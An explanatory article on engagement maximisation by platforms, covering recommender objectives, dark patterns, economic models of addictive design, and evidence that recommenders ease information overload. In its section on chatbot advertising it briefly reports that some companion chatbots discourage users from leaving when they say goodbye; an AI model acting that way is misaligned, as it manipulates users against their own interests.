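# Engagement maximisation by online platforms: commercial aim, recommender systems and dark patterns

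## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Engagement maximisation means designing or tuning an online service to get as much recorded activity as possible from its users (clicks, likes, comments, minutes watched, return visits). Companies do it mostly because activity brings in money. Critics, regulators and researchers disagree about which part of a service is responsible. Some point to how the company earns money, others to the software that chooses what each user sees, the goal engineers set for that software, or the timers and alerts around it.

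An evening on a video app contains all of these parts. A woman's phone buzzes with a notification that a channel she follows has posted a new video. She watches it and is about to put the phone down when a short countdown appears and another video starts. Ranking software selected this second video by estimating how she would respond to each of many candidates and putting this one at the top. A few videos later an advertisement plays, and the advertiser pays the company to show it to her.

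The notification brought her back, the ranking picked the next video, the autoplay timer started it and the advertiser paid. In principle, these parts are separable. The timer would work with a randomly chosen video, and the ranking would work in much the same way if every video waited for a tap. A public broadcaster could use both without selling advertisements. In practice, the parts overlap. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by a group of academic and industry experts, points out that platforms also use recommendation software to drive notifications and fill the autoplay slot, so this software may also have chosen the nine o'clock notification.

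Regulators have also treated the parts together. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, listed infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender as addictive features of TikTok. TikTok rejected the findings as "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*.

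### The claim in three steps

The claim at issue runs like this:

1. Platforms raise engagement in order to raise profit.
2. That description fits dark patterns, which are manipulative interface designs, better than it fits recommender systems as such.
3. Recommender systems also exist to reduce information overload, the condition of having more items available than a person can examine with the attention they have.

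The statement about profit concerns companies and their motives, not software. For services that depend on advertising, engagement is closely tied to profit because more time online lets a platform display more advertising, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote in a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The link is less direct elsewhere. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) observed that in many settings optimising what people see does not translate directly into revenue. The survey's contributors came from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify.

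The comparison with dark patterns can only concern designs that keep people using a service, because many dark patterns have nothing to do with engagement. A cancellation page that hides the cancel button, for example, protects a subscription fee whether or not the subscriber ever opens the app. Whether designs that keep people using a service should be called dark patterns is disputed. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law that the Commission published in November 2026, has its ban on dark patterns and its rules on addictive features in separate parts of the text (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*).

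As a response to information overload, a recommender can show people things they would not know to search for. Stray and colleagues give the example of news, since nobody can search for an event they have not heard of. Recital 70 of the Digital Services Act, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's main law on online platforms, also states that recommenders help people find relevant information. A recommender can serve this purpose and the commercial one at the same time. A feed that cuts a billion videos down to ten reduces the number a viewer must consider, even if the platform chose those ten purely to keep the viewer watching.

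### The terms

A *platform* is an online service, such as YouTube, that connects users with content, sellers or other users. The word covers the whole service and usually the company behind it, so a statement about platforms does not by itself describe any particular piece of code.

*Engagement* is recorded user behaviour, such as spending forty seconds on a one-minute clip. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that it might also include a long comment, a purchase or a completed in-feed survey, each of which is better evidence of what a person wants than a like or a passive scroll. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses a narrower definition, limited to scores "defined only in terms of the moment-to-moment actions of the user". Return visits are a borderline case, because a platform can log a visit the next day as engagement, while whether people still visit or subscribe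 months later is a matter of *retention*. The two can diverge. For example, the Knight-Georgetown Institute says that a less varied feed may be more engaging this week but make the service worse over the long term.

A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders items for a user from a larger pool, as TikTok's "For You" feed does with videos. The two definitions discussed here differ in scope, but neither mentions engagement. Stray and colleagues use the term for personalised selection and exclude search, because a search engine responds to a query and tailors its results much less. Article 3 of the Digital Services Act is broader and covers any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information, prioritise it or otherwise determine its order, including in search results. Read literally, that wording includes a *chronological feed*, which sorts posts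 by time of posting without predicting anything about users.

The *ranking objective* is the quantity that engineers build a recommender to maximise. It is usually a weighted sum of predicted user actions, but it can be a single measure. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, YouTube used expected watch time, so a video that the viewer ignored scored zero minutes and one that she abandoned after a minute scored one. Until 2012 YouTube's recommender had a different objective, click-through rate, which is the share of people shown a video who click on it. The company dropped that objective after misleading thumbnails spread across the site.

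A *dark pattern* is an interface design that deceives, pressures or manipulates users into acts they would not otherwise choose. A hidden cancel button is a standard example. Definitions differ on whether the designer must intend this effect. *Algorithmic Addiction by Design* (2025) adopts a definition from the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz, under which designers "knowingly confuse users", obstruct their real preferences or manipulate them. Recital 67 of the Digital Services Act instead covers practices that materially distort or impair free and informed choice "either on purpose or in effect". An app whose designers had no bad intentions could therefore fall under the recital but outside the first part of the scholars' definition. Courts and regulators apply formal tests that are more detailed than either definition.

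An *engagement-prolonging feature* is an interface feature that makes sessions longer or more frequent. Examples include autoplay, infinite scroll, streaks (counters that reset if the user skips a day) and notifications that prompt people to return. The term describes an effect on use, and such a feature may or may not be a dark pattern, since somebody who puts on a playlist while cooking may welcome autoplay.

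### Four meanings of "inherent"

People often say that platforms or their algorithms are "inherently" one thing or another, but they can mean very different things by the word. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, writes of the "inherently toxic design" that many leading platforms share, and in the same sentence welcomes regulators' demands to change it. This is coherent only if "inherently" means something weaker than "unalterably". The word has at least four possible meanings in the claim that recommender systems inherently maximise engagement.

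It may mean *true by definition*, just as dark patterns distort choice by definition. Software that picked items on any other basis would then not count as a recommender. Checking this only requires reading the definitions and looking for counterexamples. One possible counterexample is the early Netflix system, which tried to suggest films that a subscriber would rate highly on a scale of one to five.

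It may mean *technically unavoidable*, so that engineers who set out to build something else end up building for engagement anyway. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives the main reason to take this seriously. A company may care about keeping its users happy for years, but its software has to choose a post for one person at one moment, and nobody has a good way to trace that choice to its long-run effect. In contrast, the platform learns immediately, for every post, whether the person clicked. However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute lists inputs that do not depend on clicks or viewing time, including survey answers, settings that users choose and quality ratings by human reviewers. Whether those inputs are plentiful enough to run a large feed is an engineering question that definitions cannot settle.

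The word may also mean *commercially likely*, in which case the evidence is about incentives. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), a paper on involving users in the design of recommenders, observes that many of these systems belong to commercial platforms whose primary aims are sales, engagement, retention and ultimately revenue. This tendency allows exceptions. Stray and colleagues mention news publishers, some of which may not run their recommenders to make money, and subscription services, which have to keep their customers. The tendency could also exist even if the technical problem were easy. A recommender with a different objective might be simple to build, but a company that sells advertising might still drop it after a quarterly review.

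Finally, "inherently" sometimes means only *true of most systems now in use*. Whether the claim holds in this sense depends on which systems are counted and when. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay says that ranking by likely engagement is the primary objective of almost every recommendation algorithm on social media. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's report, which also covers search, shopping, streaming and games, calls the approach "among the most prevalent" in the industry, a more cautious claim about a wider range of systems. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the consumer recommenders of the mid-2000s as oriented mainly toward relevance, with engagement-based ranking arriving later, on Instagram in 2016. But it also says that YouTube's early system relied mainly on click-through rate, and clicks are a form of engagement, so the contrast may be less sharp than it sounds.

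The answer may differ for each meaning. A person can consistently hold that recommenders do not by definition maximise engagement, that nothing technical forces them to, and that nearly every advertising-funded company will make them do so anyway. Similarly, an interface feature such as autoplay prolongs use more or less by definition, if it works, but that does not make it manipulative or essential to a video service.

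### Where the fault might lie

One group of critics blames the business model. *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights organisations, argues that the data extraction and behavioural profiling that companies use to maximise engagement "are not incidental features of online services". An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholarship, says of attention, "It is the business model." On this view, features such as autoplay are ways to earn income, and a company that loses one still has a strong incentive to find another.

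Others blame the ranking objective. The Knight-Georgetown Institute holds that personalised recommenders, even those that use some engagement data, can serve people well if engineers aim them at long-term value to the user. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) takes a similar view in *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*. Its concern arises "when engagement becomes the objective", not simply because platforms are engaging.

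A more radical position is that training recommenders on users' behaviour is itself the problem. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately record fast, emotional reactions, so an algorithm trained on them learns what people react to rather than what they would want on reflection. If that is right, the problem could remain even without a profit motive, because a charity's recommender would also learn from clicks and views.

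In *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (2024), Esposito and Ferreira gave the name "hyper-engaging dark patterns" to interface features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. They argued that these features wear down users' attention and form habits, but they also assigned a crucial role to the adaptive algorithms that personalise what the interface delivers.

Few writers hold any of these positions in pure form, and some refuse to choose between them. Tech Policy Press' *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* treats addictive design as the way the whole service is set up, with interface features, user data and algorithms working together. *Algorithmic Addiction by Design* goes further and counts personalised recommenders as dark patterns, which rejects the distinction between the two that the claim's second step relies on.

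The European Commission took different positions within a single year. Its February 2026 findings against TikTok covered the interface and the recommender together. Its separate November findings, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, concerned the recommender's habit-reinforcing loop, in which interacting with one kind of video brings more of the same. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, officials told reporters that this second case was not about notifications or endless scrolling. They wanted TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want and not on how long they watch, a remedy aimed at the behavioural data. One official nevertheless described the investigation as "addressing a business model".

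## How user attention becomes platform revenue

For a platform that lives on advertising, income comes down to one multiplication:

revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × price per ad

Suppose ten million people each use a video app for half an hour a day, and the app shows them twenty ads an hour, for which advertisers pay half a cent each. The app then shows 100 million ads a day and earns $500,000. If the average viewer stays three minutes longer and nothing else changes, daily revenue rises by a tenth, to $550,000. The company could also earn the extra $50,000 by attracting a million more users, showing twenty-two ads an hour or charging a tenth more for each ad.

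Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, publishes figures for some of these factors. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.80 billion and an average of 3.60 billion daily users in June, 3% more than a year earlier. That is about $17 per daily user for the quarter, or 19 cents a day. The number of ads shown grew by 14%, so each daily user saw roughly 11% more of them. These figures do not show whether the increase came from longer sessions, more ads per hour or both.

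The multiplication can be checked against three quarters of results. The table uses first-quarter figures from Meta (2026) and third-quarter figures from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). Each change is measured against the same quarter of 2025.

| Quarter of 2026 | Ads shown | Price per ad | The two multiplied | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
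| First | +19% | +12% | +33% | +33% |
| Second | +14% | +12% | +28% | +28% |
| Third | +10% | +14% | +25% | +26% (advertising only) |

Advertising supplied $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter (Meta, 2026). Engagement matters to a company that relies on advertising, but by then higher ad prices were contributing more to Meta's growth than additional ads.

The four factors also affect one another. If the video app goes from twenty ads an hour to thirty and nobody reacts, daily revenue rises to $750,000. But ads annoy people, and if the average session shrinks from thirty minutes to twenty, the app is back to 100 million ads and $500,000. If sessions get any shorter, the app earns less than it did with fewer ads. With prices constant, revenue peaks when 1% more ads per hour shortens viewing by 1%. A feed that people find hard to leave lets the platform show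 more ads before revenue peaks, because people will sit through more of them before giving up. An absorbing feed can therefore raise revenue through both longer sessions and more ads per hour.

### Subscriptions and shops

A subscription removes the direct link between viewing time and revenue. Someone who subscribes for $10 a month pays the same whether she watches for three hours or sixty. An extra hour earns the service nothing, and it may cost the service money if it pays royalties each time a song or film plays.

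Viewing time benefits a subscription company only if it keeps people subscribed. If a service charges $10 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $100. Cutting cancellations to 8% raises the average to twelve and a half months and $125. Heavy viewers may well cancel less often, in which case the company still wants people to watch. But an evening that a viewer regrets, and that pushes her towards cancelling, only hurts a subscription service, whereas an advertising-funded service has already earned money from the ads she saw.

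An online shop's revenue depends on how many visitors buy, how much they spend and what share of each sale the shop keeps. A customer who finds and buys the right kettle in two minutes is worth more to the shop than one who browses for an hour and buys nothing. A recommender that shortens the search can raise the shop's profit while reducing the time people spend on the site.

### Competition for the same hours

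In the economic model in *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), a platform gets more of a user's time by making its service worse, whereas the multiplication assumes the platform can simply add time.

In the model, each platform first chooses how "addictive" to be. The user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join and then divides her attention among them. The platforms charge nothing and earn more the more attention they get. Addictiveness has two effects on the user:

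- It lowers the utility of joining, meaning the overall benefit she gets from having the service in her life.
- It raises the marginal utility of attention, meaning the benefit of spending a little more time there once she has joined.

The paper's illustrative formula shows how addictiveness can leave a user worse off while giving her more reason to continue. A user who gives attention *a* to a platform with addictiveness *d* gets a benefit of 1 − e^(−(a − d)). With no addictiveness, one unit of attention brings her a benefit of 0.63, and further attention is worth 0.37 per unit. With addictiveness at 0.3, the benefit from the first unit falls to 0.50, while the value of further attention rises to 0.50 per unit.

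Ichihashi and Kim suggest habit as one way this could happen. A person who used an app heavily last month needs more of it this month to get the same satisfaction. She takes this into account when deciding whether to install the app, but not while she is scrolling.

In the model, any part of the service can make it addictive. The paper's examples include feeds full of low-quality content that people are likely to watch, intrusive notifications, infinite scroll, the double ticks that show a WhatsApp message has arrived, and loot boxes, which are randomised prizes in video games. The model therefore describes a company's incentives but doesn't show whether the feed or the interface contributes more to addictiveness. A company that cares only about attention would use whichever was cheaper.

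Competition can make platforms either less or more addictive. A user with several platforms to choose from can refuse to join a bad one, which gives platforms a reason to be less addictive. But each platform can also take attention from its rivals by becoming harder to put down. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how scarce the user's attention is.

The paper's illustrative functions, with each unit of attention costing the user 0.5, give the following results:

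- **Half a unit of attention to spend.** A monopolist has no reason to be addictive, because she already gives it everything she has. It sets addictiveness at zero and her net benefit is 0.14. Two rivals each set it at 0.05, and her benefit falls to 0.11 even though she now has two services.
- **One unit to spend.** The monopolist raises addictiveness to 0.31, where joining is barely worthwhile and her net benefit is zero. The two rivals stop at 0.16, because she could drop either one and keep the other, and her benefit is 0.07.

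Adding platforms has much the same effect as reducing the attention a user has to give. For any fixed amount of attention, and under a mild technical condition, platforms will be more addictive when enough of them compete than if the same platforms acted as one company. Ichihashi and Kim compare this to the overuse of a common pasture. In their model, if addictive features are expensive enough to build, all the platforms would earn more under an agreed limit on addictiveness, but none would hold back alone.

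This is in some tension with the common view that engagement-maximising feeds result from too little competition. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, defend that view in an opinion article for ProMarket. They argue that users stay on a dominant platform because everyone else is there, so the platform can neglect them and cater to advertisers. Ichihashi and Kim's model leaves out this kind of lock-in and assumes that users can foresee an app's effects and stay away. If they can't, the main restraint on addictiveness in the model is weaker in practice.

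Still, TikTok's history seems to fit the model better than it fits the diagnosis. TikTok's arrival did increase competition, and YouTube and Instagram responded with similar feeds. Cooper and Arnao acknowledge this, but reply that the new designs were still optimised for predicted engagement because all the ad-supported rivals face the same incentives. They may be right, but their reply suggests that more ad-supported competitors would not help much.

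The model's conclusions also depend on the assumption that gaining attention requires sacrificing quality. Ichihashi and Kim solved another version in which a feature makes a service both better and more absorbing, as a well-chosen recommendation might. In that version, competition always improves quality. So the argument about competition can't be settled without knowing which features gain attention by improving the service and which do so by making it worse.

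### Charging a price or capping use

If platforms in the same model charge for access and earn nothing from attention, they all set addictiveness to zero, because a better service lets them charge more. Even so, Ichihashi and Kim show that users would not necessarily be better off paying.

In an example with two platforms, a user has exactly one unit of attention and loses nothing by spending it. The same formula gives her a benefit of 0.79 from two paid services, but she pays 0.31 in fees and keeps 0.48. Two free services are addictive and bring her only 0.56, but she keeps all of it. She is better off with the free services because her bargaining position is stronger. If she drops one, she can spend the time on the other, where extra attention is worth a lot to her, so each platform has to offer more to keep her. The proof covers the case where total attention is fixed and there are at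 least two platforms. A monopolist that charges a price takes the whole benefit.

A regulator can also cap use, which the paper calls a digital curfew. With a single platform, the regulator can limit the user to the time she would have spent if the service were not addictive. The platform then gains nothing from making its service addictive, so it stops doing so. With several platforms, a cap on total time can reduce addictiveness but cannot remove it, because the platforms still compete for shares of that time. A separate cap for each platform would remove it.

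In this model, people would not impose such caps on themselves, even though everyone would gain if everyone did, because one person's limit has too little effect to change how a company designs its app.

### Quality under three business models

In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (September 2026), Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim model a monopolist that can sell subscriptions, show ads or do both. They prove that the quality it chooses to offer is at least as high with subscriptions alone as with both, and at least as high with both as with ads alone.

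Suppose a streaming company has some keen viewers, who would pay a lot, and some casual ones, who would pay little. Without ads, the company earns most by setting a high price and losing the casual viewers. Ads make it worthwhile to serve them too, on a cheap or free plan. But keen viewers can switch to that plan, so the company has to keep its premium price low enough to stop them. Better content makes the cheap plan more tempting, and this costs the company more when casual viewers receive more content. Improving content therefore becomes a worse investment as advertising becomes more profitable.

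In the paper's example, a company offers one programme with one ad that nobody minds. With no advertising revenue, the company chooses a quality of 1.25 and sells to half of its potential viewers. As revenue per ad rises towards 0.37, quality falls to 1.11 and the audience grows to two-thirds. Above that level, the company's best choice is to spend nothing on quality and give the programme to everyone. The sudden collapse in quality is specific to this example, but the decline in quality as ad revenue rises is a general result of the basic model.

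Those results rest on strong assumptions: there are no competitors, serving another viewer costs nothing, the people who value content most also dislike ads most, and nobody can ignore the ads. The model does not include time spent, so the results give a reason to worry about quality under ad funding that is unrelated to engagement. They don't show that ad-funded companies build compulsive products.

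In some of the paper's extensions, higher advertising revenue can instead lead the company to invest more in quality. This can happen if better content makes the ads beside it more valuable, or if providing and watching content is costly. Ichihashi and colleagues also note that an earlier model by Choi and Jeon, in which consumers are all alike, leads to the opposite prediction about hybrid platforms.

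An advertising-funded service can be lower in quality than a subscription service and still benefit consumers more in total, because it reaches more people. In a separate example with content quality fixed, advertising reduces consumers' total benefit when each ad earns less than about 0.23, because they put up with ads and get little in return. Above that level, advertising increases their total benefit, because many people who would otherwise have had nothing get access.

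### From "engagement pays" to "platforms maximise engagement"

There is a strong case that platforms have an incentive to increase engagement, at least where advertising funds them. This does not necessarily mean that they will push engagement as high as they can. If a user spends an extra hour on the platform today but gets fed up and leaves, the platform may lose many more hours of use later.

*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models this choice. Each time a user opens an app, the company picks something to show her, which affects both its immediate revenue and her satisfaction. Her accumulated satisfaction determines how likely she is to keep using the app. If she stops, "friction" makes her less likely to come back. In the simple version of the model, the company does best either by bringing her satisfaction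 to some level and holding it there, or by showing her whatever earns most until she leaves.

Companies may forgo revenue now to keep a user. This is more attractive when the user is worth a lot over her lifetime and when small improvements noticeably affect whether she returns. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, it said it expected people to spend less time on the site.

The same paper describes how an addictive rival can change the number of ads a platform shows. In its example, which uses Instagram and invented numbers, a moderately interested user opens the app on 60% of days and an addicted user on 90%. The company can leave the moderately interested user at 60%, or give up some revenue at the start to raise her interest. The first option is worth 12.4 units over time and the second 12.1, so the company leaves her at 60%.

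Now suppose competing apps become more addictive. Each time she skips a day on Instagram, the chance that she opens it the next day falls by half, because she may have got hooked on something else. Leaving her at 60% is now worth only 9.4 units, while investing is worth 10.7, so the company invests. Calvano and colleagues suggest that investing could mean showing fewer ads. Instagram then earns less than before, even though she uses it more.

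Showing fewer ads makes the service more pleasant, as competition is meant to do, but it can also be an investment in getting someone hooked. In the example, the state that the company pays to put the user in is labelled addiction. A company's concern for retention is also only partly reassuring. It rules out tactics that drive people away, but people can keep returning to things they wish they used less. Cooper and Arnao report that TikTok's recommender has two key metrics, time spent on the app and continued use over time, so at least one large platform tries to maximise both.

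Advertisers are another possible check, since they care about sales rather than minutes. An ad view is presumably worth more when the viewer is attentive and might buy something. Meta's rising ad prices fit the idea that companies gain from making each ad more valuable, though demand for advertising could also explain them. If good content makes ads work better, a platform has a commercial reason to provide it.

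Advertisers and users can want different things. Better targeting can raise the price of an ad without improving the rest of the feed. Cooper and Arnao argue that better ways of maximising predicted engagement benefit advertisers substantially more than consumers.

"Maximise" is therefore too strong if it means getting the most minutes today regardless of the consequences. A profit-seeking platform funded by ads should want as much engagement as it can get without losing too many users or lowering its ad prices too much. That could still be far more than its users would choose for themselves, and the models above cannot determine how much more.

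### Advertising and subscriptions in AI chatbots

AI chatbot companies now face the same choice, but their costs rise more with use. Showing a video to one more person costs a platform very little, while a chatbot company pays for computing power every time its chatbot answers a question. A flat-fee subscriber who chats all evening adds to the company's costs but not its revenue. This should give chatbot companies less reason to encourage long conversations, although some companion chatbots discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye.

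Once a chatbot carries advertising, each additional answer can earn revenue. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Users could avoid the ads by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer messages a day on the free plan. By the end of August, the company reported that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The option of fewer messages makes the trade unusually visible, since users can get extra messages in exchange for their attention.

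*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models when a chatbot should include an ad in an answer. An answer with an ad earns money immediately if the user reads it. An answer without one earns nothing immediately and still uses computing power, but it makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. In the model, the best policy is to show an ad only when it earns more now than the ad-free answer would bring in later. This policy shows more ads when they pay well or users don't mind them much, and fewer when subscriptions are more valuable.

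In the simulations, companies that showed many ads earned more at first but lost users and gained subscribers more slowly. Switching to ad-free answers later did not make up for these losses. The direction of this result depends largely on the assumption that seeing ads makes people more likely to leave. The simulations illustrate how the damage builds up, but they do not measure what real users do.

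Competition also leads the chatbots in this model to show fewer ads, while in *Addictive Platforms* it could make services worse. The two results are compatible because ads and addictive features affect users differently. Ads make a chatbot less attractive both to choose and to keep using, so a company with rivals has reason to show fewer. An addictive feature puts people off joining but makes them less likely to leave once they have joined. Chatbot companies could also compete by making conversations harder to end, but Zhang and colleagues model only the choice about ads.

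Ji and colleagues studied the full set of plans that a single chatbot company might offer. The company chooses the quality of the answers, the amount of advertising and the price for each plan. Better answers cost more to produce but also make the ads more valuable, because a chatbot that better identifies what someone wants can match them with a more relevant product. The researchers assume this effect on ad value and do not measure it. Ads make the answers less useful, since people may trust the answers less or hold back information. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants cited in the paper, 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation if ads were introduced.

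When the company offers both ad-free plans and plans with some ads, some of the people who see the most ads gain, because ads pay for useful answers they would not get if the company sold only subscriptions. Premium subscribers, who see no ads, lose because the company makes its middle plans worse. This leaves them a poorer alternative to switch to, so the company can charge them more for the same service.

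Limiting advertising can help consumers, but a strict limit does not always do so. In some of the settings studied, consumers as a group do best under a moderate cap. This makes the cheaper plans more useful and leaves enough revenue to fund them, whereas a complete ban removes that revenue.

Cheaper computing lets the company afford better answers and leads it to show fewer ads on plans that include them. Total advertising revenue can still rise if costs fall far enough, because the remaining ads appear beside better answers and each earns more.

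## How recommender systems reduce information overload

In a 1971 talk, the economist Herbert Simon observed that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in context in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He compared information to a neighbour's pair of rabbits, which made lettuce scarce once they had bred. Information uses up its recipients' attention as rabbits use up lettuce.

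Simon drew from this the design rule that a new computer or department relieves everyone else only if it takes in more information than it passes on. An assistant who reads a hundred reports and forwards three meets this standard. *Information and Attention*, a commentary on the talk, sums up the rule as "Listen and Think More, Talk Less".

### The first filtering systems

In 1992 David Goldberg and three colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described Tapestry, an experimental mail system for people who were receiving more electronic documents than they could read. Readers could record their reactions to a document, and others could filter by those reactions. Someone who trusted three colleagues' judgement could ask for every newsgroup article that any of them had answered. The Xerox team called this "collaborative filtering". In Tapestry, it worked only for people who already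 knew whose judgement to trust.

In 1994, Paul Resnick, John Riedl and colleagues at MIT and the University of Minnesota introduced GroupLens for Usenet, a network of public discussion groups with far more articles than anyone could follow. Readers scored articles from one to five. The software identified readers who tended to agree and used their scores to predict how much each person would like an unread article.

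Neither system sold advertising or had a target for time spent. Good predictions saved readers time by letting them skip articles. Both systems fit the usual definitions of a recommender, so recommenders do not maximise engagement by definition. Tapestry did learn from behaviour, though, because it counted a reply as a sign that an article was worth reading, and this kind of learning is older than the advertising-funded feed.

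### How collaborative filtering works

Suppose three people have rated some films from one to five. Ana has not seen the last two.

| | Heist | Romance | Western | Space opera | Documentary | Musical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Chloe | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The method GroupLens used starts with the four films that Ana, Ben and Chloe have all rated. Each person's average for those films is 3. Ben tends to like what Ana likes, and the correlation between their ratings is 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Chloe tends to like what Ana dislikes, and the correlation between their ratings is −0.8.

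To predict Ana's rating for the documentary, the software starts from her average of 3. It then looks at how far each of the others rated the documentary above or below their own average, and weights these differences by the correlations. Ben rated it 2 points above his average and Chloe rated it 1 point below hers:

3 + (0.8 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1)) ÷ (0.8 + 0.8) = 4.5

The same calculation gives 1.5 for the musical. Chloe's ratings are as useful as Ben's, because her dislike of a film suggests that Ana will enjoy it. The software needs no information about the films themselves.

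Ben and Chloe's average rating is 3.5 for both films, so a public chart of average ratings could not help Ana choose between them. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Stars*, tested this in a large online experiment. When people agreed about which product was better, seeing ratings helped them choose well. When tastes differed, ratings did not make people better off, but algorithmic recommendations did.

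A theoretical paper, *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025), calculates how much personalisation adds to a common ranking when the pool of items is very large. It treats an item's value as a mix of quality, which everyone agrees on, and personal taste. If both follow a bell curve, its formula implies that perfect personalisation adds about 3% to the gain from a common ranking when taste has a weight of 20%, and about 41% when the weights are equal. Where people mostly agree, a bestseller list therefore provides nearly all the benefit of perfect personalisation without using data about the individual.

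In a large service's ratings table, almost every cell is empty, unlike in Ana's. One solution is matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item and combines them to estimate the missing ratings. It is still hard to estimate ratings for items that few people have rated, so recommenders tend to suggest popular items instead.

### Recommendations as a saving in search costs

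Suppose a site has 10,000 videos, one in a hundred of which would please a particular viewer, and she needs twenty seconds to judge each one. If she browses in random order, she will look through about 100 videos to find a good one, which takes 33 minutes. If a recommender gives her a list on which one video in four is good, she will look through only four on average, which takes 80 seconds. In general, the expected number of videos she examines is one divided by the share that are good.

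Economists have estimated the cost of this effort. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023) reviews estimates ranging from seven cents a minute for people choosing a restaurant online to between $35 and $170 for buying American car insurance. At seven cents a minute, the viewer's search costs $2.33 without ranking and nine cents with it.

However, she would probably not search for 33 minutes. If a good video is worth 50 cents to her and checking one costs 2.3 cents, searching is worthwhile only if at least one video in 21 is good. She therefore gives up immediately and does something else if the videos are unranked, but finds one and watches it if they are ranked. A useful recommender can thus reduce the time people spend searching and increase the time they spend on the site.

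If a site grows from 10,000 videos to a million and one in a hundred is still good, a viewer can find a good one as quickly as before. The search takes longer if the share of good videos falls, or if she wants the best video, because she would have to check them all. Checking even the original 10,000 would take her 56 hours.

Ordering items also gives a platform influence over what people choose. *Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019) shows that demand for a product falls the further down a list it appears, because shoppers stop looking once they find something good enough. Stopping early saves people time, but it also makes them unlikely to notice if the platform has placed something better further down.

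### Evidence from a film site with nothing to sell

The GroupLens lab still runs MovieLens, a free, non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) used the site to test whether recommendations change what people watch, and why.

For each user, the experiment took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three equal groups. Films in the first group could appear among the site's "top picks". Films in the second appeared only in a survey asking what rating the user expected to give them, which brought them to the user's attention without recommending them. The site did neither with films in the third group. The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users.

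In the comparison the researchers consider more precise, and with their stricter measure of viewing, people watched 1.2% of the films in the control group, 1.4% of those in the survey group and 3.2% of those in the recommendation group. Reminding people that a film existed therefore had a small effect, and recommending it had a much larger one. With a looser measure based on when users entered ratings, the reminder accounted for almost half of the total increase.

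Recommendations seem to work partly by giving people information. Users were several times more likely to open a film's details page if the site had recommended it, whereas the survey alone made no difference. Recommendations also made people more certain of how much they would like a film, but only if they had been very unsure before. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a later version of the paper by Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, also concludes that information matters more than exposure.

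This is good evidence that a non-commercial recommender can help people choose. The participants were keen film-watchers who had each rated more than 100 films, so the effect on casual viewers may differ. The main outcome was the number of films watched, not how much people enjoyed them.

### Evidence from online shops

In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (2024), Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov analysed a large randomised experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair. Some shoppers saw personalised rankings and others saw rankings based on bestsellers. Those with personalised rankings bought more and searched more. The extra searching is consistent with personalised rankings saving effort because, as in the video example, people look at more items when each one is more likely to be worth a look.

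Donnelly and colleagues then used a model of search to estimate consumer surplus, which is how much shoppers gain beyond what they pay. Personalisation increased it substantially, even though the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profitable products. They suggest that retailers may put customers' interests first in order to keep them. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) similarly found in simulations that new ranking methods benefited both the platform and consumers.

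Wan and colleagues ran an experiment on the website of a mid-sized American retailer with more than 35,000 products. They randomly assigned visitors to see product pages with or without four recommended alternatives. Those who saw recommendations were more likely to buy, and they bought cheaper products that seemed to fit their tastes better. Recommendations mostly replaced other browsing, as each additional visit to a recommended product took the place of about 0.65 visits to category pages and 0.12 visits to search pages.

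The finding about price is easy to interpret, but the finding about taste is less secure. Wan and colleagues inferred how well a product suited a visitor from the recommender's own scores, which reflect what earlier visitors viewed and bought together. They checked that these scores predict purchases, but a recommender will still tend to do well on a test that uses its own scores.

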